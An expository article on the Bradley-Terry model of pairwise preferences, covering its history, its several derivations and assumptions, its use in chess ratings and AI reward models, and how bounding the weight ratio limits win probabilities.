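# The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise preferences and the bounds on its probabilities

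## What the Bradley-Terry model says

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of comparisons between two items. It gives each item a positive number called its weight. The probability that one item beats another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so an item of weight 3 beats an item of weight 1 with probability 3/4. The items may be chess players, soft drinks or chatbot answers, and a win may be a checkmate or a person's preference for one of the two. Statisticians mostly use the model to find the weights that best fit a record of past results.

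The model is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, decades after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used it to rate chess players. Today, public leaderboards use it to rank AI systems based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and developers use it to train reward models, which are networks that score how good an answer is.

### Comparing instead of rating

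People can say which of two answers is better without sharing a rating scale, so a generous rater and a harsh one can still agree. Marks out of five are harder to interpret because nothing fixes what a 4 means. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out that raters need careful training before they share a scale, and that even then the scale can vary between people, or within one person from day to day. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, also favoured pairs for taste testing because the senses tire and judging is easier with few samples at a time.

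Comparisons carry less information than ratings, since two ratings show which item is rated higher but a comparison doesn't reveal the ratings, yet direct comparisons can be more accurate. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 workers, randomly assigned to rate items or compare them. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and found that direct comparisons had the lower error rate on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted ratings. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%, where no right answer exists and "error" meant disagreement among workers. Workers also finished the comparing version sooner, but a good part of the time saved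 probably came from giving one answer per pair of items instead of one per item. Shah and colleagues take the errors as a sign that people do not compare two things by first rating each of them.

A newer experiment, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also kept the judges the same. Fifteen experts both rated and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement between experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings from ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the numbers.

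Ratings still have some advantages. Comparisons put the paintings in order but in arbitrary units, so to convert that order to a 1–5 scale, Zhao and colleagues still needed the paintings on whose marks the experts agreed. Ratings can also take less effort. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) considers how to pick the top few items from a larger field, where comparing two items that turn out to be the worst nearly wastes a judgment. Comparisons do better once the contenders are known and need to be ordered.

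People are inconsistent whatever the format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first thought one response much better and 58.6% where they had thought it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but 68% is the agreement we would expect, ignoring ties, from a person who favors one response with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reasonable model of such choices therefore predicts how often an item wins, and lets that frequency depend on how far apart the two items are.

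### What the data look like

A comparison experiment produces a table of counts. Bradley reprints one that Otto Dykstra published in 1960, from a taste test of four versions of the same product. Each row shows how often tasters chose one version over each of the others.

| Version | over 1 | over 2 | over 3 | over 4 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 28 | 15 | 23 | 66 |
| 2 | 112 | – | 46 | 47 | 205 |
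| 3 | 39 | 17 | – | – | 56 |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | – | – | 45 |

The 372 comparisons are spread very unevenly across the pairs. Tasters compared versions 1 and 2 with each other 140 times but never compared version 3 with version 4.

Data for training AI systems have much the same form. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Viewers could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers recorded a clear choice as 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, recorded a draw as a half for each, and dropped the pairs that viewers could not compare. With chatbots, the items are usually two responses to the same prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes answer scales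 with five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". For training, developers have often kept only which response was preferred, not by how much. The basic model also allows only a win for one side, since Bradley's version excludes ties.

### The formula in three forms

Write w_i for the weight of item i and p_ij for the probability that i wins against j. The model is

p_ij = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

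The two items' probabilities of winning add up to 1. If their weights are equal, each wins with probability 0.5. If the weights are 3 and 1, the item with weight 3 wins with probability 3/4 = 0.75.

Odds give a shorter version. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p / (1 − p). Here 1 − p_ij is w_j / (w_i + w_j), the denominators cancel, and

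p_ij / (1 − p_ij) = w_i / w_j.

So the odds are just the ratio of the weights. In the example they are 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1.

The third form replaces each weight by its natural logarithm, the score s_i = ln w_i. A weight has to be positive, while a score can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by w_i gives 1 / (1 + w_j / w_i), and since w_j / w_i equals e^(−(s_i − s_j)),

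p_ij = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. Weights of 3 and 1 correspond to scores of 1.10 and 0, so the gap is 1.10, and σ(1.10) is again 0.75.

Authors use different names for the weights and scores. Zermelo called the weights *Spielstärken*, "playing strengths". Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep "strength" for the weight and call the score "utility" in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Researchers working on reward models call the score the "reward".

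Scores are better than weights for judging how far apart items are. Bradley and Terry recommended using them for this in 1952, in a passage that *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints. Weights of 1 and 2 give the same 2-to-1 odds as weights of 10 and 20, but the difference between the second pair is ten times as large. The difference in scores is 0.69 for both pairs.

Applying the model to the taste test requires weights for the four versions. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability of the observed results under those weights. For independent comparisons, this is the product of p_ij over every win of an item i against an item j. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that maximizes this product. Bradley's estimates for versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Version 2 should then beat version 1 with probability 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108)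 = 0.83, or about 116 times in 140. The tasters chose it 112 times. Nobody tasted versions 3 and 4 together, but the weights imply that version 3 should win about 62% of the time. This prediction depends on the results for the other five pairs and on the formula being right.

### Why only ratios and differences matter

Bradley's four weights add up to 1 by convention. Multiplying every weight by c turns the formula into c·w_i / (c·w_i + c·w_j), and c cancels. Weights of 3 and 1, of 300 and 100, and of 0.75 and 0.25 all give a probability of 0.75. Multiplying the weights by c adds ln c to every score, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so scores of 6.10 and 5 give the same probability as scores of 1.10 and 0. Zermelo made the strengths of his chess players add up to 100. Many statisticians now make the scores add up to zero.

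Multiplying the scores changes the probabilities. Doubling them, for example, squares the weights, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1 and the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores.

A single score therefore means nothing by itself. A response with a reward of 6 may be excellent or dreadful, depending on the scores of the other responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute amount of value. It recommends judging the model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data, whether its probabilities are accurate, and what behavior it leads to. The formula is a workable approximation, and the same work stresses that using it does not require believing that human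 values really are single numbers or really follow a logistic curve.

The most familiar scale for the scores is the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Since ln 10 is about 2.303, one unit of the original score is 400 / 2.303, or about 174 Elo points. A player who is D points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| Odds | Probability | Score gap | Elo gap |
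|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.78 to 1 | 0.640 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.750 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 3.16 to 1 | 0.760 | 1.15 | 200 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 2.30 | 400 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 4.61 | 800 |

A player rated 100 Elo points below an opponent is still expected to win 36 games in 100. In chess, where draws are common, the probability is an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so ratings of 1500 from two separate pools of players can't be used to predict how their holders would fare against each other.

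### From chess to chatbots

Organizers of chess tournaments ranked players by games won, which works when all players meet each other equally often. Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English version 2001) begins with that arrangement, but Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments where this fails and a player's total depends partly on the luck of the pairings. Some citations date the original German paper to 1928 and others to 1929. According to the statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo asserted the formula without deriving it and chose the strengths by what amounts to maximum likelihood, then a very young method. The worked example was the New York tournament of 1924, won by the former world champion Emanuel Lasker. Lasker, who was also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 to express appreciation.

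The psychologist Louis Thurstone had published a similar model in 1927, using the normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The subject then received little attention for about 25 years. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and Lester Ford found it again in 1957. Bradley later wrote that Zermelo seemed to have been first.

One of Bradley and Terry's examples compared roast pork from hogs fed three different diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven. Pooling their results gave the diets weights of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which don't describe either judge's preferences.

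In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom about choice, so some authors call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later applications, including wine tasting, animal behavior, journal citations and the choice of fonts. The idea reached its widest audience through chess. The United States Chess Federation adopted Elo's ratings in the early 1960s, and the World Chess Federation followed about ten years later. Elo's own tables used the normal curve, which gives nearly the same numbers as the Bradley-Terry formula.

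Christiano and colleagues brought the formula into the training of deep neural networks in 2017. They fitted a network to people's choices between clips and likened its rewards to Elo ratings, because a difference in reward predicts which clip a person will choose, much as a difference in rating predicts who will win at chess. Developers have since applied the same method to chatbots, with individual responses as the items. On leaderboards such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the items are AI systems.

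## Where the formula comes from and what it assumes

Zermelo applied the formula to chess without deriving it, but many starting points lead to it. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen. The four below start from a rule about choices, from noisy judgments, from a race and from a principle for handling limited information. Each is enough to derive the formula, so evidence against one premise doesn't rule the formula out.

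### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's choice axiom, from 1959, is that the odds between two items do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose the customers of a café choose coffee with probability 0.5, tea with 0.3 and milk with 0.2, so the odds of coffee against tea are 5 to 3. If the milk runs out, those odds should stay the same, so the probability of coffee rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625.

To get the formula, let the weight w_i be the probability that someone chooses item i from the full list. Now cut the list down to items i and j. Under the axiom their odds are still w_i / w_j, and since their two probabilities must add up to 1,

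p_ij = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

The axiom's key assumption is that other options are irrelevant to the choice between two, and economists call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Luce thought of people as choosing in stages, first settling on a shortlist and then picking from it. He accepted that the choice of shortlist could affect the outcome of a complicated decision, but in a simple one, a customer should be equally likely to end up with coffee whether they first narrow the list to hot drinks or decide in one step.

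### Scores plus noise

Another derivation starts with a person who judges each item imperfectly. Their impression of item i is its score plus random noise, s_i + ε_i, and they pick the item with the larger total. Economists call this a random utility model. The noise could come from one person's changing impressions or from differences between people. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the two are formally equivalent, because a person who draws new tastes for each choice produces the same probabilities as a random sample of people with fixed tastes.

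The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the noise for each item is independent and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that Gumbel noise is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). (Older papers call this distribution the double exponential, and McFadden calls it the Weibull, a name that now usually means something else.)

Let d = s_i − s_j. Item i wins when ε_j is less than ε_i + d. If ε_i equals x, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over all values of x, with the Gumbel density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

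p_ij = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−(1 + e^(−d)) e^(−x)) dx.

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into an easy integral from 0 to infinity:

p_ij = ∫ e^(−(1 + e^(−d)) u) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d).

Item i wins exactly when ε_j − ε_i is less than d, so the calculation also shows that the difference between two independent Gumbel noises has a logistic distribution.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological argument from 1967 for expecting Gumbel noise. It supposes that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its noise is approximately normal. If it is the strongest of them, its noise is approximately Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, because the maximum of many independent draws tends toward that distribution.

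Pairwise comparison data can't confirm that the noise is Gumbel. *Logit* (2009), a textbook chapter on choice models, credits McFadden with proving in 1974 that the formula for choices from a list requires Gumbel noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that pairs alone don't require it, because other distributions also have logistic differences, although they are "not at all appealing". Yellott also showed that only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom when people choose among three items as well as two.

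Yellott also found a milder premise that leads to Gumbel noise. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered ten identical servings of each, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models that add independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this.

### A race between two clocks

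One way to derive the formula is to imagine that each item has an alarm clock that rings at random, at a constant rate equal to the item's weight. The item whose clock rings first wins. In a very short time dt, clock i rings with probability w_i dt and clock j with probability w_j dt. Whenever the first ring comes, it therefore came from clock i with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). This derivation assumes constant rates, so that the time already spent waiting makes no difference.

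A match decided by the first goal, between two teams that score at constant rates, works the same way. The race is also equivalent to the Gumbel model. If clock i rings at time T_i, then −ln T_i equals s_i plus Gumbel noise, so the clock that rings first is the one with the largest total.

If a team needs several goals to win, the probabilities no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and as the target grows they approach those of Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise. A sudden-death penalty shootout does give the Bradley-Terry formula. In each round both teams take one penalty, and the first team to score when the other misses wins. Suppose one team scores 80% of its penalties and the other 60%. Each team's weight is its odds of scoring, 4 for one and 1.5 for the other, so the stronger team wins with probability 4 / 5.5 = 0.73. If a team has to get two goals ahead, Hamilton and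 colleagues' result implies that the weights are squared, to 16 and 2.25, which doubles the gap between the teams' Bradley-Terry scores and raises the probability to 0.88.

### Maximum entropy

The entropy derivation makes no claim about how people choose or how games unfold. Suppose an analyst knows only how often each pair of items met and how many wins each item had in total. Many sets of probabilities would match those totals. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the set with the most uncertainty, and so to assume as little as possible beyond the known facts. The entropy of a single comparison with win probability p is

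−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when the result is certain and largest when p = 0.5.

Let m_ij be the number of comparisons between i and j. The analyst maximizes the total entropy of all the comparisons, on the condition that each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A small increase in p_ij changes the total entropy at the rate −m_ij ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)). It also adds to the expected wins of i at the rate m_ij and takes away from those of j at the same rate. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a number s_i to the condition on each item. At the maximum the effects must cancel:

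−m_ij ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) + m_ij (s_i − s_j) = 0.

Dividing by m_ij leaves ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = s_i − s_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model with the multipliers as scores.

The key premise is that the probabilities have to match only the win totals. In Dykstra's taste test, version 3 won 39 comparisons against version 1 and 17 against version 2, or 56 in all. Bradley's weights predict 36.7 and 19.3 wins, which are slightly off for each opponent but also add up to 56.

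Luce doubted that maximum entropy was a suitable principle for human choices. Hamilton and colleagues warn that matching expected wins to actual wins ignores the bias that small samples can cause. For example, a player who has won all three of their games probably didn't have a 100% chance of winning each one.

### Normal noise instead of Gumbel noise

Thurstone's 1927 model also adds noise to each item's score, and the item with the larger total wins, but the noise is normally distributed. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the noise has the same variance for every item. The probability that i beats j is then Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and x is i's score minus j's, divided by the standard deviation of the difference in noise.

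Thurstone did not insist on the normal curve and wrote that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". Yellott remarks that Thurstone was unlikely to think of the Gumbel distribution, which only became prominent in statistics the following year.

The two models are hard to tell apart because their curves nearly coincide once the scales match. Camilli (1994) explains in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* that the largest difference between σ(cx) and Φ(x) is smallest when c = 1.702, where it is just under 0.01. That is still large relative to an upset probability of about 0.01. The table converts logistic probabilities to normal ones by dividing the score gap by 1.702.

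| Logistic probability | Normal probability | Upsets, logistic | Upsets, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.741 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.902 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 290 |
| 0.999 | 0.99998 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

No single constant makes the curves agree everywhere. Linacre's *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function* gives the ratio needed at each point, which rises from about 1.6 near a probability of 0.5 to 1.8 at 0.96.

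The choice between the models therefore hardly matters for well-matched items. Yellott mentions a large set of pair comparisons that the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1969. The Bradley-Terry formula, Thurstone's model and a third model by Dawkins all fitted them very well. It would take many comparisons between badly matched items to distinguish the logistic curve from the normal one. A probability of 0.999 from either model depends heavily on the assumed noise.

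### Rankings of more than two items

The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings of more than two items. A person picks a favorite from the whole list, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a favorite from the remaining items in the same way, and continues until every item is ranked. For items with weights 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

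*Choosing to Rank* (2018) shows that building a ranking by repeated choice always gives a Plackett-Luce model if the choices satisfy Luce's axiom. The axiom covers only single choices, so extending it to rankings requires another assumption. Luce supplied one, called the ranking postulate, as Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*.

If all the alarm clocks keep running, the order in which they ring is a Plackett-Luce ranking. Adding more clocks doesn't affect whether clock i rings before clock j, so the probability that i ranks above j is still w_i / (w_i + w_j), however long the list. In the example, the item of weight 3 ranks above the item of weight 1 with probability 3/4.

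### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom concerns options that are nearly the same. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, and it is now usually illustrated with buses. In Rodríguez's version, from *The Conditional Logit Model*, half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus. Nobody cares about the color. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers will presumably take the red one, and the split between train and bus will be 1 to 1. But Luce's axiom requires the odds of the train against the red bus to stay at 2 to 1, which absurdly implies that two thirds of the blue bus's passengers would switch to the train.

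McFadden gives the example of a choice among a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color and trim. People split evenly between any two of these, so all three pair probabilities are 1/2. When offered all three, half of the people should still choose the pony, and a quarter should choose each bicycle. The Bradley-Terry model fits the pairs perfectly with equal weights, but extending it to three options through Luce's axiom gives each a probability of 1/3. Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise would give the same result, because options with equal scores and independent, identically distributed noise are equally likely to win.

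The mistake is therefore to treat the noise as independent, because someone with an unusually high opinion of one bicycle will have a high opinion of the other. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied a model with normal noise that allows for such correlations. They proved that no number of pair comparisons can reveal the correlations, because infinitely many versions of the model give the same pair probabilities. With the pony and the bicycles, for example, every pair probability is 1/2 whether or not the noise is correlated. The correlations can be learned from people's choices of the best of three items.

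The objection matters less for pairs alone because a comparison of two items has no third option whose removal could change the odds. But it still has some force. Suppose people prefer a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one at odds of 99 to 1, and are evenly split between the plain bicycle and the pony. The formula then puts the odds of the bicycle with the bell against the pony at 99 to 1, although few people who preferred the pony to the plain bicycle would switch because of a bell.

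Near-duplicates also cause problems for AI models that pick from a list of options. These models commonly turn each option's score s_i into a probability with the softmax function, which divides e^(s_i) by the sum of these terms over all the options and so satisfies Luce's axiom. Listing one of two equally good options twice therefore raises its combined share from 1/2 to 2/3. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) calls this "option splitting" and corrects for it by discounting options with similar internal representations. An older remedy is psychologist Amos Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, in which a person repeatedly picks a feature and drops every option that lacks it. Both buses then tend to be kept or dropped together, but the analyst has to specify which features the options share.

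### Independent comparisons

Users of the model normally assume that comparisons are independent given the weights. Without this assumption, the likelihood would not be a simple product of the probabilities of the individual results.

Each comparison must use a fresh draw of noise for both items. If a person formed one impression of each of three items and used it throughout, the three pairwise results would always agree with a single ranking. With fresh noise and equal weights, a quarter of the time the results form a cycle, in which each item beats one of the others. Splitting one person's ranking of three items into three pairs therefore doesn't produce three independent comparisons.

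*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with "no annotator effects", among the model's assumptions, and adds that real data often violate them. Bradley and Terry's pork experiment is a small example, because its two judges differed widely over the first diet. If both had the same probability of choosing it in every comparison, a gap at least that wide would occur only about 2% of the time. Twenty comparisons by two such judges reveal less about tasters in general than one comparison by each of twenty people.

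### What the formula assumes about annotators

Early work on reward models adopted the formula without explaining what it implied about the annotators, the people who compare the responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, identify three assumptions that together lead to it:

1. Every response to a prompt has a fixed true reward.
2. An annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and always picks the response with the larger total. The only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair.
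3. The difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows the standard logistic distribution, independently and in the same way for every pair.

A randomly chosen annotator then prefers response i to response j with probability σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i and s_j are the responses' true rewards. Assuming the differences are normally distributed, rather than logistic, gives Thurstone's model.

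The logistic assumption can hold for every pair of responses at once. Sun and colleagues point out that it does when the biases for the individual responses are independent Gumbel variables. The difference in bias between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the difference between 1 and 2 and the difference between 2 and 3. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but these two differences aren't independent, because both involve the bias for response 2.

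People often change their answer when they repeat a comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that an annotator always makes the same choice. The random utility derivation of the formula works just as well if some of the noise comes from changes in a person's mood or attention. But these changes mean that disagreement in the data doesn't come only from differences in taste.

Researchers can also drop the assumption of a Gumbel distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of quality ratings for each response. Bradley-Terry is the special case where these are Gumbel distributions of fixed shape. The predicted distribution can have two peaks when annotators disagree. The best version averaged 74.2 on four tests of reward models, against 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry reward model, but the two used different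 underlying language models, so the gain can't be attributed to the change of distribution alone.

That method still treats the ratings of the two responses as independent, which may be the least realistic assumption. Suppose some annotators like short answers and others like long ones. When both responses are short, this taste affects them equally, so annotators should mostly agree on which is better. When one is short and the other long, the same gap in true reward should produce more disagreement, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probability in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) counts differences between annotators, along with cyclical preferences, among the ways people violate the model.

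## How bounded weights limit the preference probabilities

The Bradley-Terry formula allows any probability strictly between 0 and 1. An item of weight 999 beats an item of weight 1 with probability 0.999, and a larger weight would bring this closer to 1. Researchers who prove theorems about the model usually rule out such extremes by limiting the ratio between any two weights. For example, if no weight is more than nine times another, no item can beat another with a probability above 0.9.

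### The bound and its proof

Suppose every weight lies between a and b, where a is greater than zero. Write κ = b/a for the weight ratio bound, which is the largest allowed weight divided by the smallest. Then for every pair of items,

1 / (1 + κ) ≤ p_ij ≤ κ / (1 + κ).

To prove this, let r = w_i / w_j. The ratio r is largest when w_i = b and w_j = a, which makes it κ. It is smallest when the weights are the other way round, which makes it 1/κ. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by w_j gives

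p_ij = r / (1 + r) = 1 − 1 / (1 + r),

which rises as r rises. So p_ij is at most κ / (1 + κ) and at least (1/κ) / (1 + 1/κ), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + κ).

No tighter limits are possible, because when an item of weight b is compared with an item of weight a, the probability that the first is preferred equals the upper limit and the probability that the second is preferred equals the lower limit. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) gives the same two limits in its analysis of how accurately the weights can be estimated from comparisons.

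In Dykstra's taste test, Bradley's estimated weights run from 0.108 to 0.519, so their ratio κ is 4.8. Under those weights, every preference probability lies between 0.17 and 0.83, including the one for versions 3 and 4, which nobody compared with each other.

The same result holds for scores. If the weights lie between a and b, the scores lie between ln a and ln b, so two scores differ by at most R = ln κ, the score range. The logistic function σ always increases, and therefore

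σ(−R) ≤ p_ij ≤ σ(R).

This argument works for any increasing link function, the function that turns a score gap into a probability. For Thurstone's model, the limits are Φ(−R) and Φ(R), with scores measured in units of the standard deviation of the difference in noise.

| κ | R | Elo gap | Smallest probability | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 120 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
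| 2.72 | 1 | 174 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 241 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 382 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 512 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 798 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 6.91 | 1,200 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 22,026 | 10 | 1,737 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Once κ is large, multiplying it by ten divides the smallest probability by about ten.

Any finite list of positive weights has a largest and a smallest, so some κ always exists. The bound becomes a real assumption when a researcher fixes κ in advance or holds it constant while the list grows. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) hold it constant as the list grows in *Rank Centrality*, which introduces a method for estimating the weights. They argue that if one of n items had a weight around n times greater than the rest, it would win almost every time, and an analyst could take it off the list. Removing it would not affect the probabilities for the other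 pairs. Similarly, adding one very weak item can raise κ from 9 to 9,000 without changing any of the original probabilities.

The bound limits how far apart two items' weights can be, but still lets them be arbitrarily close. Negahban and colleagues tested their method on 400 simulated items with κ set to 10 and a constant ratio of 10^(1/400), or about 1.006, between each weight and the next. The best item beats the worst 91% of the time, but each item beats the one just below it only 50.14% of the time. More generally, n items within a score range R must include two whose scores differ by no more than R / (n − 1), so a long list with a small κ always contains near-ties.

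### From probabilities back to weights

Conversely, if every item on the list has at least probability ε of beating every other item, then the largest weight is at most (1 − ε) / ε times the smallest. Let κ be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The weakest item beats the strongest with probability 1 / (1 + κ). This is at least ε, so 1 + κ is at most 1/ε, and κ is at most 1/ε − 1 = (1 − ε) / ε.

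One way to choose a plausible bound is to estimate how often a user would pick the response they like least over the one they like most. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), a study of how well training on comparisons serves people with different tastes, uses 1% as an illustration. The converse then gives κ = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 and R = ln 99, or about 4.60.

A 1% rate of upsets may be too high for some questions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that people often prefer one response almost without exception, for instance when a question has a single correct answer. If they chose the wrong answer one time in a thousand, R would have to be at least 6.9, or at least 13.8 for one time in a million. If they never chose it, no finite R would be enough.

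### A chain of three items

The converse requires a floor on the probability for every pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B in 90% of their comparisons, B beats C in 90% of theirs, and nobody compares A with C. Weights of 81, 9 and 1 fit both results exactly and imply that A would beat C with probability 81/82, or 0.988. Every observed win rate is at least 10%, but κ is 81 rather than 9.

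Now suppose an analyst sets κ = 9. The model can still fit either result alone, because weights of 9 and 1 give a probability of 0.9, but it cannot fit both exactly. Let x be the score gap between A and B, and y the gap between B and C. Fitting both results would require x and y to each equal ln 9, about 2.20, but the bound limits x + y to at most ln 9.

If the two pairs have the same number of comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate splits the range equally. The average log-likelihood of a comparison between A and B is

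f(x) = 0.9 ln σ(x) + 0.1 ln σ(−x),

and for B and C it is f(y). The curve of f bends downward everywhere, so for a fixed total x + y, the sum f(x) + f(y) is largest when x = y. Since f also keeps rising until its gap reaches 2.20, the best fit uses the whole range. Each gap is therefore half of ln 9, which is ln 3. The weights are 9, 3 and 1, and both probabilities fall to 0.75.

The bounded model fits these results poorly. With 100 comparisons of each pair, it predicts 75 wins for A over B and 75 for B over C, but the observed count was 90 for both. The observed results are about two million times less probable under the bounded weights than under weights of 81, 9 and 1.

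When people compare one pair more often than another, the fitted probability for that pair comes closer to its observed rate. If A and B have ten times as many comparisons as B and C, the best fit under κ = 9 gives A a probability of about 0.87 against B, and B about 0.58 against C.

Longer chains require a much larger κ. For five items in which each beats the next 90% of the time, κ must be at least 9⁴ = 6,561. An analyst who chooses a bound from typical pairs is therefore likely to set it too low for the whole list.

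### Different notations for the same bound

Papers state the bound differently, and similar-looking symbols can differ by a factor of two. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) uses κ for the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, while Lee and colleagues use h and Negahban and colleagues use b. Other papers bound the scores instead. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that every score lies between −B and B, and divides each score gap by a noise level, written τ in the table, before applying the link function.

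| Source | Assumption | R | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | largest weight at most h times the smallest | ln h | h |
| Shah and colleagues (2015) | scores from −B to B, noise level τ | 2B/τ | e^(2B/τ) |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | rewards from −Rmax/2 to Rmax/2 | Rmax | e^(Rmax) |
| Gölz and colleagues | utilities from 0 to 1, sharpness β | β | e^β |

In the last row, a utility measures how much a person values an item, and the sharpness β multiplies utilities before they enter the logistic function. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature.

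Suppose one paper sets B = 5 with a noise level of 1, and another sets Rmax = 5. In the first paper, scores can differ by up to 10, so the lower-scored option may win as rarely as 1 time in 22,000. The second limits the difference to 5, which means the lower-scored option wins at least about 1 time in 150. Mistaking B for the full range therefore gives the square root of the correct maximum odds.

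The limit also depends on the link function. In simulations of Thurstone's model, Shah and colleagues set both B and the noise level to 1, which allows a gap of up to 2 between weights. The best item then beats the worst with probability at most 0.977. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same settings would give a limit of 0.881.

### Normalizing weights and scores

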